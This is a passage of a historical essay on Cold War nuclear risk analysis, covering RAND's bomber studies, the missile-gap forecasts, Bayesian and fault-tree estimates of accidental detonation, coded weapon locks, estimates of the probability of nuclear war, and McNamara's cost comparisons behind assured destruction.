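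Extra bombers can make up for separate failures, such as engine trouble or a navigator's mistake, but they help much less if something affects the whole operation, such as a leak of the plan. RAND examined one case of early detection, but it could not estimate how likely such a failure was because nobody had attempted an attack like this. Blackett was right that the analysts had not shown that the attack would work, but they had shown that it might, which was still worrying.

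### What an enemy could do

Wohlstetter thought a defense had to work against a competent enemy. In the 1958 essay that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, he called it "a fatal mistake to count on poor planning by an aggressor." RAND's 1956 report made the same point by quoting a British admiral at Gallipoli, who said that soldiers "always go for the thickest place in the fence." The report said the United States could not count on such gallantry from the Soviet Union.

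This argument is strong when applied to tactics, because a Soviet planner could choose a new route a week before an attack without any American knowing. It is weaker when applied to the size of the enemy's forces, which take years to build and are harder to hide. The CIA analyst Roland Inlow estimated that deploying 500 ICBMs on the forecast schedule would take as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. There was no sign of such an effort, and planners should have used that as evidence.

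In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the missile gap had disappeared because the agencies were now asking what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Many senators distrusted the change, but even the new forecast for the following year was at least 35 times too high.

Wohlstetter later found that American forecasts in the 1960s had instead tended to underestimate Soviet forces. In a 1976 essay, also in Zarate and Sokolski, he challenged a common claim from the 1969 missile defense dispute, that exaggerated forecasts drove the arms race. He examined 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet bombers, ICBMs and submarine missiles that Secretaries of Defense had presented. The middle of the forecast range exceeded the actual number only twice, and even the top of the range reached it only nine times.

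Forecasts of Soviet ICBMs became less accurate as the 1960s went on. In January 1964 McNamara warned Congress that past estimates had been too high, then gave a forecast for 1967 that turned out to be 120 silos too low. Wohlstetter thought the forecasts were low partly because the intelligence agencies were overcorrecting for their earlier overestimates during the missile gap. Many officials also believed the Soviet Union wanted only a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities.

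A reply to Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books said that the reverse was true and that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the official worst case. Wohlstetter's evidence is better for the forecasts he covered, because he compared each one with what the Soviet Union later deployed. But he started his count in 1962, just after the missile gap had ended, so he left out the largest overestimates. Together, the two periods suggest that planners should have chosen forces that would do reasonably well whether the forecast was too high or too low.

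### Insurance against an unlikely attack

The best defense of the 1956 recommendations is that they were insurance, worth buying whether or not the forecasts were right. A homeowner insures against fire without expecting one, because the premium is small and the loss would be very large. RAND's protection program would cost $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense. The Air Force needed to commit less than $60 million of that immediately, for research, prototypes, negotiations and other work that would take a long time.

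The program was worth buying if the loss from an attack, multiplied by the reduction in the probability of attack, was greater than the program's cost. Suppose the loss is valued at $1,000 billion, which is low for a war that could kill tens of millions of people. Spending $3.4 billion would then be justified if it lowered the chance of an attack over the six years by 0.34 percentage points, or about 1 in 300. For the first $60 million, a reduction of about 1 in 17,000 would be enough. Someone who thought a Soviet attack very unlikely could still support the spending on that basis. Starting with the small sum also let the government wait for better intelligence before deciding on the rest.

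The result depends on the price of the bomber shelters. Air Force officers said the shelters might cost $10 billion or more, although Kaplan thinks the officers objected mainly because shelters would compete with programs they preferred. At $10 billion, the program would have to reduce the chance of an attack by 1 in 100, which is harder to assume.

Such a large loss would not by itself justify matching every missile the Soviet Union might build, because the calculation also depends on how much a purchase reduces the risk. More weapons on exposed bases would have reduced it very little, as RAND had found when it compared spending $3.4 billion on extra bombers with spending it on protection.

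Matching the Soviet force also costs more when the estimate of its size is higher. A government that believed the 1957 forecast would have bought hundreds of missiles to match a force that barely existed, whereas better warning and faster takeoffs would have been useful against the bombers the Soviet Union already had. New missiles, unlike fire insurance, can also increase the danger they are meant to guard against, because they can give the other side a reason to build more of its own or, as Schelling had argued, to strike first.

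Supporters of a larger Air Force drew the opposite conclusion. The Air Force Association's magazine cited Wohlstetter in arguing that American deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal." Kaplan writes that senior officers accepted the findings about vulnerability once they saw that expected losses on the ground were a reason to order more bombers. George Keegan, a SAC intelligence officer, claimed in briefings that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs could not rule out such missiles, so SAC could request any number of weapons to match them.

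## How did analysts estimate the risk of nuclear accidents that had never happened?

Analysts worked out which failures would have to combine to set off a bomb, looked for evidence about those failures in smaller mishaps, and used statistics to judge how much they could infer from a record without an accidental nuclear explosion. They had to estimate how likely an accident was, whereas RAND's calculations of bomber losses had assumed a Soviet attack and did not require an estimate of its likelihood.

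Fred Iklé estimated the risk of nuclear accidents for RAND in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), working with Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, and Albert Madansky, a statistician in his early twenties. They considered the danger that a crash, fire or faulty circuit might set off a weapon, and the danger that somebody with access to one might explode it without orders. According to Chicago Booth's *Albert Madansky Professor Emeritus Obituary*, Madansky had no earlier cases to count, so he turned to Bayesian statistics, which start from a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. He also had to study each component of the bomb to see where trouble could begin.

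### Why the record looked so good

By 1958 the United States had kept nuclear weapons for 13 years without an accidental nuclear explosion, and SAC was inclined to think the risk was close to zero. But there had been serious accidents. In 1950, for example, two bombers carrying atomic bombs crashed, and the conventional explosives in the bombs blew up.

The design of the early bombs helps explain why such crashes caused no nuclear explosion. An implosion bomb uses a sphere of high explosive to squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium. In these bombs the core was a separate capsule, which the crew would insert only after takeoff. The batteries were also a safeguard, though nobody had designed them as one. They had to be charged, lasted less than a month once charged, and stayed out of the bomb until a crew prepared it for a mission.

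Both safeguards were disappearing as Iklé's group did its work. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes the change from the perspective of an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems. In 1957 the first "sealed-pit" weapons, with the core built in, entered the stockpile. New thermal batteries could sit inside a bomb indefinitely until an electrical pulse activated them. A weapon now always contained everything it needed to explode, and SAC was beginning to keep loaded bombers on regular ground alert.

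SAC had also put some of the older bombs on alert with their capsules already in the insertion mechanism. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that supplied the weapons, learned of this only when heat from the capsules caused reliability problems. The 13 years without an explosion therefore mostly involved bombs in a much safer condition than the ones SAC was now loading.

### What follows from zero accidents

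Suppose, to take invented figures, that the Air Force has made 10,000 flights with complete weapons and has had no nuclear detonation. If every flight has the same chance, p, of causing one, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a detonation is (1 − p)^n. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, the Air Force would still have a 37 percent chance of completing all 10,000 flights safely. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably plausible, an analyst can set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

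p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 flights without an accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the flights alone cannot establish that.

Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* examines attempts by the Army and Sandia in the 1950s to define an acceptable risk by comparing expected deaths with those from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. The Army set the acceptable risk of a hydrogen bomb exploding in the United States at 1 in 100,000 a year. Demonstrating a rate that low from experience alone would take about 300,000 years without an explosion. After 13 years without one, the upper bound on the risk was still about 20 percent a year.

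The Bayesian calculation asks what to expect next. An analyst who begins by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely has what statisticians call a uniform prior. After n trials without an accident, the analyst averages over the values of p, giving the most weight to those that best fit the record. The chance that the next m trials will also be free of accidents is then:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

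After 10,000 flights without an accidental nuclear explosion, the estimated chance of at least one in the next 10,000 flights is almost exactly one-half.

This alarming result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Under a uniform prior, a bomb is as likely to explode on more than half of its flights as on fewer than half, and no engineer believed that. The table shows what three analysts would conclude from the same 10,000 flights.

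| Belief before the flights | Chance of an accident in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 50 percent |
| Same, plus engineering tests worth a million safe flights | 1 percent |
| Even odds that an accident is impossible, otherwise every rate equally likely | 0.005 percent |

The second analyst has added a million to n. The third is nearly convinced that accidents are impossible, because 10,000 safe flights would be certain if accidents were impossible and very unlikely at most other accident rates. Madansky's kind of argument is a good answer to someone who infers zero risk from a record of zero accidents, but it cannot supply the true rate, because the estimate depends so much on what the analyst believed at the start.

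The upper bound also holds only if the trials remain alike. If only 500 of the 10,000 flights carried sealed-pit weapons, the upper bound for those weapons is 6 in 1,000, which is 20 times higher. The total risk also depends on the number of flights. At a rate of one in a million per flight, 10,000 flights a year give a 1 percent annual chance of a detonation, while 500,000 flights give 39 percent. An air force that puts more bombs on alert can increase the total risk even if each bomb is as safe as before.

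### Breaking an accident into steps

Analysts can learn more about the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion by dividing the event into steps. Suppose that 1 flight in 10,000 ends in a crash, that 1 crash in 100 closes the bomb's arming switch, and that the rest of the firing system then works 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying these invented figures gives one nuclear explosion per billion flights. Nobody could observe a rate that low, but crashes and damaged switches happen often enough to provide evidence about the early steps.

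Multiplying the probabilities can understate the risk if analysts treat failures that happen together as independent. A crash that closes the switch might also send current through the firing system. If the crash raises the probability of that current from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the risk is 100 times greater. Engineers began to map such combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back through the events that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities where several things must all go wrong, and roughly add them where any one would be enough. Stevens dates Sandia's adoption of the method to between 1964 and 1966.

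He also recalls an accident from his Army service in 1952–53. A technician was testing a practice warhead, into which instructors often wired faults as a challenge, and saw a reading that meant battery power had arrived too early. He pulled out the arming plug to make the warhead safe, which fired the detonators. Removing the plug had cut off a voltage that was restraining a vacuum tube in the firing circuit. Had the weapon been real, its hundreds of pounds of high explosive would have killed everyone in the building. A list of component failure rates would not have revealed the danger, because it came from the way the parts were connected.

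Analysts could learn from near misses only if somebody had recorded them. Carl Carlson, a Sandia engineer who was in contact with Iklé, reviewed earlier accidents in the late 1950s and found few data and little understanding of exactly what had happened. Sandia's engineers had no suitable way even to hear about new accidents. Carlson's work did turn up practical faults. For instance, the control box in nearly all the bombers let a crew member arm a bomb with two simple switch movements.

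The best-known near miss came in January 1961, when a B-52 crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) discusses a government expert's later conclusion that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. Sandia's engineers had argued in 1955 about whether a low-voltage safety switch was enough. Don Cotter wanted a high-voltage switch as well in his bomb. Lee Hollingsworth, who was responsible for the Mark 39, thought it unnecessary, and Sandia let each build his own design.

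In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller described how people drew opposite conclusions from such events in 1962, when the public knew of about 50 weapon failures without a nuclear detonation. Some were satisfied, almost complacent, that the safeguards worked, while others doubted that so large an arsenal could stay safe. Goldsboro alone could not show which view was right. The country was never in much danger if the switch would hold in 99.9 percent of such crashes, but it was lucky if the switch would hold in only half. A switch of the first kind is only about twice as likely as one of the second to hold in a single crash, so one success is weak evidence for either view.

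Even a longer accident record gives only a loose upper bound on the risk. Blair (2014), in a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, cites a document listing at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968, including 32 serious accidents. If those 32 are treated as equal trials, the absence of a nuclear explosion implies that the chance of one was at most about 9 percent per accident. The Defense Department's standard, adopted in 1968, was one in a million, and it would take three million accidents without a nuclear explosion to show from experience that a weapon met it.

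Engineers therefore have to support such a figure in other ways. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how they combine testing, modeling, analysis and design features. This is a sensible way to build a safer bomb, but it makes "one in a million" a design target, and confidence that a bomb meets it depends on whether the engineers have thought of everything that might happen in a crash.

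### From the memorandum to the locks

Iklé's memorandum proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing unless it had moved as it would in a real attack. In a later account reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), he said he had also recommended putting two people in charge of all critical controls. He recalled that Curtis LeMay, by then the Air Force's second-ranking officer, heard about the study and ordered his staff to carry out every recommendation.

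The evidence for RAND's influence is fairly good on rules about the people who handled nuclear weapons. Stevens says that Iklé's work helped lead to the program for screening them. But he credits much of the thinking behind both that program and the two-man rule to John Rawlings, an Air Force lieutenant colonel on an early safety review group. In 1959 SAC's bombers began to receive a second switch, which Sandia had proposed. It required another crew member to agree before anyone could release a bomb.

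Some work on the sensors had begun before RAND issued the memorandum in October 1958. That January, an Air Force safety group said that anyone who knew the circuits of a new missile warhead could detonate it with some equipment and a little time. Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer in charge of the design, responded by adding switches that would close only when they sensed the motion of a missile in flight. The Army's arsenal objected that a safety device might stop the warhead from working when needed. Sandia turned the switches around so that they responded to launch instead of reentry, which met part of the objection.

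A notice of Madansky's death posted by Tifereth Israel states that the RAND report recommended what became known as Permissive Action Links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. Stevens agrees that Iklé may have been the first to conceive of such a lock, but the device itself came from Don Wilkes at Sandia, who had invented a switch operated by a series of electrical pulses. Sandia's engineers were interested in it for demolition charges, which don't fly to their targets, so a motion sensor would have nothing to detect.

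In 1960 they described the switch to Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. That December Agnew traveled to Europe with members of a congressional committee, who were disturbed by how weakly the United States controlled its weapons at allied bases. Agnew realized that a coded switch could help. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) likewise gives control over allies as the original motive.

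RAND proposed the idea early and probably had some influence through Iklé's contacts with Sandia's engineers, but the decision to install the locks came nearly four years later and for a different reason. LeMay could not have carried out that recommendation in 1958, because Sandia had no coded lock ready to install. Some officers also later resented the locks as civilian interference.

Even a well-designed safeguard reduces the risk only if people use it. When the Air Force later loaded an improved bomb, the B61-5, on F-4 fighters in Europe, the aging aircraft lacked the equipment to send the bomb's special safety signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it as late as possible. The Air Force instead bypassed the device that received the signal, so the bombs stood on alert without one of their two main protections against accidental detonation. A fault tree based on the bomb's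 drawings would have counted both protections. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, similarly emphasizes human behavior in assessing how much risk there was during the decades without an accidental detonation.

### From bombs to wars

Analysts later applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. In 2008, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published an estimate of the risk of nuclear war through a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) sets out its four steps.

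| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An event that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 3 in 50 years, or 6 percent a year |
| The event produces a crisis | 1 in 3 |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10 to 50 percent |
| Its use leads to full-scale war | 10 to 50 percent |

The product is an annual risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent, or 1 to 22 percent over 50 years. Hellman called this estimate a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. The first two steps are based on a handful of historical cases, while the last two are judgments that account for the whole width of the range.

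Hellman tried to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war from all causes only to the nearest power of ten. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he dismisses 10 percent as almost surely too high and settles on about 1 percent. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 supports rejecting 10 percent much more than it supports choosing 1 percent. At 10 percent a year, the chance of 75 years without a nuclear war is about 1 in 2,700. At 1 percent it is 47 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 93 percent, so the record is little help in choosing between the two lower rates.

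If a bomb had exploded at Goldsboro, people would have survived to record it, but a full-scale nuclear war might leave far fewer people to calculate its probability. Anyone able to look back is therefore more likely to see a history without such a war. How much this should weaken a peaceful record as evidence of safety is disputed, but it cannot strengthen it.

*What Are the Odds* (2013) also uses Bayesian reasoning, on the ground that classical methods are inadequate when data are so scarce. It covers escalation from crises, false alarms and terrorism, and estimates that there was a more than 50 percent chance of nuclear war in the preceding 66 years, or slightly over 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The agreement with Hellman adds only a little confidence in the two estimates, since both draw on much the same crises and need similar judgments about how close each one came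 to nuclear war.

Other analysts have focused on war by mistake. RAND has published fault trees showing how American or Russian leaders might misread an event as an attack. In these models, a sensor gives a false alarm, officers at successive levels fail to recognize that it is false, and a leader decides to launch. Records exist for the early steps, because false alarms are common and most go no further than the first review. Nobody has data on how often a leader who believed an alarm would launch, or how much more likely this would be in a crisis. Published estimates of the annual probability of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia range from about 1 in 100,000 to 7 in 100, depending largely on whether the model allows for a mistaken launch outside a crisis.

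Historical cases can help fill in the middle steps. Andrew Bennett, in a collection edited by Scouras, identifies 12 cases in which leaders used, considered using, or may have considered using nuclear weapons, and 13 close calls involving accidental or unauthorized detonation. Scouras concludes that the most likely routes to nuclear use in the Cold War were quite different from the large, deliberate attack that preoccupied strategists. RAND had put far more effort into analyzing that attack than into studying the accidents and misunderstandings that later records revealed.

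### Whether such estimates can guide policy

Many people think probabilities of nuclear war are too poorly grounded to use. Hellman, who wants governments to use them, explains part of the difficulty by comparing a crisis with a cooling pump in a nuclear power plant. The pump is either working or broken, and engineers have records of many pumps. A crisis can be more or less severe in countless ways, and the leaders in it react to one another. An analyst who gives a crisis a 30 percent chance of escalating has no set of similar crises to check that estimate against. Multiplying several such guesses can produce an answer that looks much more exact than any of them.

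One reply is that governments act on such judgments anyway. Officials who keep missiles ready to launch on warning rely on false alarms being caught in time, whether or not they estimate the probability. Writing down the steps at least lets others see which judgment the policy depends on and dispute it.

Iklé could recommend locks and two-person control without knowing the annual probability of a detonation. When an accident requires several steps, and the risk is the product of their probabilities, halving any one of them halves the total. A second switch that halves the chance of an unauthorized release therefore halves the risk of a detonation, whether that risk started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Iklé's recommendations would not have changed if Madansky had chosen a different prior.

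That reply fails when a measure reduces one danger but increases another. Suppose a slower launch procedure would eliminate war by false alarm but tempt an enemy to launch a deliberate surprise attack, raising the probability of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points a year. The slower procedure would reduce the overall risk of war if the risk from false alarms is 7 percent a year, but increase it if that risk is 0.001 percent. The published range includes both figures, so analysts cannot use it to tell whether the slower procedure is safer. Another fault tree will not narrow the range much without better evidence about how leaders behave.

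The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review that Congress requested, examined the methods but did not produce a new estimate. RAND had found earlier that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

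## How did cost comparisons turn McNamara against defending cities?

McNamara at first favored attacking weapons rather than cities. Soon after he took office in early 1961, William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, briefed him on a counterforce strategy. If the Soviet Union attacked, the United States would strike back at its bomber bases and missile sites, avoid its cities, and keep a protected reserve. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare American cities, because the reserve could still destroy their own. McNamara presented the strategy to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962 and to the public in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, that June.

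McNamara's staff had already estimated what sparing cities might achieve. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) covers a war that begins with a surprise Soviet attack. If the attacks hit both cities and military targets, about 75 million Americans and 65 million Soviet citizens would die. If they hit only military targets, with weapons exploding at ground level, the deaths would fall to 56 million Americans and 21 million Soviet citizens. Sparing cities might save 19 million Americans, but only if the Soviet government cooperated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a digest of McNamara's statements, records no Soviet response to the offer to spare cities.

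McNamara had trouble with the strategy from the start, according to Shapley's biography of him, *Promise and Power*. Britain and France were furious because they thought he wanted to end their independent control of their nuclear forces. Critics asked why a country planning to destroy Soviet missiles would wait for the Soviet Union to fire them. The strategy also complicated the fiscal 1964 budget, because the Air Force could cite it to justify almost any number of missiles and bombers.

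### The cheapest way to save people

Counterforce was one of several ways to reduce American deaths, and nobody had compared them all on the same terms. Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, took on that comparison after going to work for the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, in 1962. His team finished a first version in January 1964. McNamara then had the armed services and the civil defense office supply detailed studies, which Kent's team combined in *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964). The team asked what share of Americans would survive in the 1970s for given amounts of Soviet spending on attacking them and American spending on damage limitation.

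The team began with fallout shelters. For $5.2 billion, the country could build 240 million shelter spaces and save 40 to 60 million people in a wide range of attacks, at roughly $100 a life. Shelters strong enough to resist blast saved far fewer lives for the money. Extending them from 23 cities to 100 would cost about $12 billion and save another 4 to 5 percent of the population, at more than $1,000 a life. The team therefore put fallout shelters first in every case. Missile defense and blast shelters saved similar numbers of people, but the team chose missile defense because it also protected factories.

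The team needed a common unit to compare a shelter with a submarine hunter, so they used the kilopound, a thousand pounds of missile payload. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of a warhead's yield, Y, so the area that n warheads can destroy is proportional to n × Y^(2/3). Their total weight is roughly proportional to the same quantity, so a kilopound does about the same damage to a large city whether it consists of a few big warheads or many small ones. The team could then compare what each type of defense would cost to offset one more kilopound.

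Every type of defense had diminishing returns. Suppose an American warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying a missile in its silo. A second warhead aimed at the same silo adds only 24 percentage points (0.4 × 0.6), so each kilopound it destroys costs two and a half times as much. Kent recalls in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), that an Air Force general wanted two warheads for each silo and insisted that the chance was 90 percent. That would have weakened the general's case, because the second warhead would then add only 9 points. The general complained to LeMay, who opened a meeting by saying he intended to demote Kent but dropped the matter after hearing the arithmetic.

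The cheapest combination is the one in which another dollar would save the same number of people wherever the government spent it. If a dollar spent on missile defense saves more people than a dollar spent on hunting submarines, moving money to missile defense saves lives at no extra cost. Kent's team read these returns off graphs for each type of defense and adjusted the spending until they matched. For 70 percent of Americans to survive a Soviet force costing $37 billion, Kent gives a total of $28 billion, divided as follows:

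- $12.8 billion for missile defense
- about $6 billion for missiles to attack Soviet forces
- $5.2 billion for fallout shelters
- about $3 billion for bomber defense
- about $1 billion for antisubmarine forces.

### How the Soviet Union could respond

Kent's team assumed that Soviet planners would adapt to the new defenses. In the team's calculations, a Soviet missile carried one ten-megaton warhead if its target city was undefended, and five much smaller warheads and 22 decoys if the city was defended. The defense could not tell the decoys from the warheads. The team also assumed that Soviet planners knew where the defenses were and would choose targets to kill as many people as possible, either by avoiding the defenses or by overwhelming them.

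The Soviet Union could also change the size of its missiles. Large missiles carry payload more cheaply, but each one gives the United States a more valuable target. For each Soviet budget, the team worked out the missile size that would leave the most payload after an American attack. American counterforce weapons had some value even if they never destroyed anything, because the threat pushed the Soviet Union toward smaller, less efficient missiles. If the United States spent $2 billion on these weapons, the Soviet Union would have to spend $6 billion to have 1,000 kilopounds of payload left after an attack. The Soviet figure rose to $18 billion if the United States spent $10 billion.

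The team's model of the Soviet response was incomplete because it did not let Soviet planners move money between missiles, submarines and bombers to exploit the weakest American defense. For each dollar the Soviets spent, limiting damage generally cost the United States more against a force of only land-based missiles than against a mixed force.

The table gives two measures of cost at different levels of survival. The first is total American spending on damage limitation for each dollar the Soviet Union spent on its $37 billion mixed force. The second is the cost of offsetting one more kilopound with defenses around the cities.

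| Americans surviving | US cost per Soviet dollar | Cost of offsetting one more kilopound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $0.40 | $3.6 million |
| 60 percent | $0.60 | $6.7 million |
| 70 percent | $0.80 | $9.5 million |
| 80 percent | $1.20 | $20 million |
| 85 percent | $1.40 | $33 million |
| 90 percent | $1.70 | $67 million |

The first measure does not look hopeless, and the 1964 report concluded that the United States could limit damage significantly "within reasonable costs." But these ratios come from a war in which American missiles hit Soviet silos before the missiles inside were launched, so only about 22 percent of Soviet land-based missiles survived to attack. If the Soviet Union fired first at American cities, about 14 percent fewer of the population would survive the $37 billion force. Against a larger force, with the United States spending $54.5 billion, survivors fell from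 80 to 56 percent of the population.

The second measure is more useful for judging an arms race because it shows the effect of additions to the Soviet force. By the team's cost formula, a typical Soviet missile cost about $5.4 million per thousand pounds of payload delivered, after allowing for missiles that failed. For 70 percent of Americans to survive a Soviet first strike, the United States would have to spend about $1.75 to offset each additional dollar of Soviet spending, and for 90 percent to survive, about $12.

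Kent remembered showing McNamara ratios of defensive to offensive cost of about 2 to 1 at 70 percent survival and 6 to 1 at 90 percent. He wrote that the published ratios were too low because they used the official exchange rate between the ruble and the dollar. That explanation is doubtful, since the 1964 team had priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers were building them. Much of the gap could be due to which side was assumed to strike first. The published figures still support his main point, that adding to an attack was cheaper than defending against the addition.

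The United States could also cancel a Soviet missile defense for less than the defense cost. With an American-style system, the Soviet Union would spend about $2 million to shoot down each incoming object. A kilopound of American payload could hold five small warheads, so stopping it would cost $10 million. The United States could add another kilopound on new submarine missiles for about $7 million. It would therefore spend about 70 cents for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on defense, provided it was willing to attack the defended cities as well as the undefended ones.

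These conclusions did not depend much on the price of any one weapon. When the team doubled the cost of each type of defense in turn, the total cost of saving a given share of the population rose by at most 25 percent. Which side fired first mattered much more.

### McNamara's conclusion

According to Kent, McNamara said this was a race the United States would probably not win and should avoid. Critics would point out that if 70 percent of Americans survived, some 60 million would be dead. McNamara proposed negotiating a treaty with the Soviet Union to restrict nationwide defenses, which might lead to limits on offensive weapons.

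Kent was recalling a meeting from more than forty years earlier, but McNamara's public statements fit his account. In 1966 McNamara told senators that the Soviet Union could strengthen its first strike for substantially less than the United States would have to spend on further damage limitation. He thought no American program could keep deaths below tens of millions, even if the United States struck first.

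McNamara had other reasons besides the calculation. He had been retreating from the Ann Arbor strategy before Kent's team finished, and the war in Vietnam was beginning to compete for money. Kent exaggerates when he says the administration more or less abandoned damage limitation. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara still considered modest programs in case deterrence failed. He rejected only a force meant to keep American deaths very low whatever the Soviet Union did, which he called very expensive and probably infeasible.

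Kent's work also kept some counterforce in American plans. Enthoven had argued against aiming missiles at Soviet silos because the United States would not strike first, so the silos would be empty by the time it retaliated. Kent's team found that one warhead per silo was worth buying even if only a fifth of the silos still held missiles, and Brown and Enthoven accepted that figure.

### How much destruction was enough

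After damage limitation became a secondary aim, McNamara needed another way to decide how many weapons to buy. He used assured destruction, the ability to destroy a stated share of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing a first strike. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the supporting estimates in their 1971 book, *How Much Is Enough?* According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the book, McNamara had used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress.

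The table gives their estimates for one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union, assuming a population of about 247 million. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15 percent | 59 percent | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 million | 21 percent | 72 percent | 150,000 |
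| 400 | 74 million | 30 percent | 76 percent | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 million | 39 percent | 77 percent | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44 percent | 77 percent | 33,000 |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47 percent | 77 percent | 18,000 |

The first warheads would hit the largest cities, and later ones would have to hit smaller towns or places already in ruins. Enthoven and Smith argued that beyond a few hundred delivered warheads, the added destruction was not worth its cost. The argument is strongest for industry, where increasing the attack from 400 warheads to 1,600 raises the share destroyed by only one percentage point.

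The argument from diminishing returns is weaker for deaths, because the curve has no sharp bend. Going from 200 warheads to 400 would kill another 22 million people, and so would going from 400 to 800. The second step takes 400 more warheads instead of 200, but the table cannot show whether threatening those additional 22 million people would help deter an attack.

The number of deaths also depends on whether Soviet civilians have shelter. Kent's team assumed the Soviet Union would build fallout shelters, and on that assumption the United States would need 790 megatons to kill 30 percent of the population, about twice as much as in Enthoven and Smith's table. Other assumptions give much lower numbers. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* uses 1999 population figures and a model that includes large fires, and calculates that 51 weapons of about half a megaton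 each could threaten a quarter of Russia's people.

Given a damage model and an assumption about shelters, analysts could calculate roughly how destruction grew with the number of warheads, but not how much destruction Soviet leaders would find unacceptable. Enthoven and Smith called the standard of destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry a "judgment" by McNamara, which the president and Congress accepted.

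Early in 1965 McNamara told Congress that the standard was a quarter to a third of the population and about two-thirds of industry, but by 1968 he was using Enthoven and Smith's lower figures. By interpolation from the table, the number of delivered warheads needed to meet the population standard fell from between 290 and 550 to between 180 and 290.

The planned force hardly changed. In 1964 Kent's team had assumed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines, and McNamara gave the same totals in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*. If the percentages had determined the size of the force, a lower standard should have led to a smaller force.

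Some of the difference was a deliberate margin. To deliver 400 warheads, the Air Force needed more than 400 missiles, because some would be under repair, fail to launch or break down in flight. Kent's team expected 69 percent of Minutemen to work, so the Air Force would need about 580, or about 1,160 if a Soviet attack destroyed half of them first. McNamara also planned for a stronger Soviet attack than he expected. But in 1967 the weapons on alert alone numbered more than 2,200, many more than he needed to deliver the 400 warheads he used as a yardstick.

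Some strategists reject the whole approach. In a 2012 Brookings paper, Keith Payne argues that deterrence is too uncertain for anyone to be confident that a particular number of weapons will work, and that an arsenal has purposes besides deterrence. This is a fair objection to treating 400 warheads as a scientific finding. It is less helpful to a secretary of defense, who has to choose some number for his budget. Payne also accepts that even a rigorous answer involves speculation.

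### The standard and the war plan

Assured destruction did not describe what the United States would do in a nuclear war. According to *335 Million Dead* (2019), an American attack under a 1960s plan would mainly have struck Soviet, Chinese and Warsaw Pact nuclear forces and command posts. Even the smaller version, using only forces on alert, would also have struck 199 Soviet cities and killed or injured 37 percent of the Soviet population. Most of the injured would eventually have died. Burr (2023) puts the deaths from a full attack at 108 million, about half the population. Planners therefore expected to kill far more people than assured destruction required, although most of their targets were military.

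Critics concluded, with good evidence, that assured destruction was a device for holding down budgets. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1965), a draft memorandum on strategic forces, compares service proposals of about $50.5 billion for fiscal years 1967 to 1971 with McNamara's recommendation of about $27.3 billion. Between fiscal 1962 and 1967, annual spending on strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion to $5.1 billion, and on strategic defenses from $2.2 billion to $1.4 billion, while the total defense budget rose by more than a third. The Joint Chiefs' staff thought the cuts in defenses looked unwarranted given the growing Soviet threat, but allowed that Vietnam might explain some of the change.

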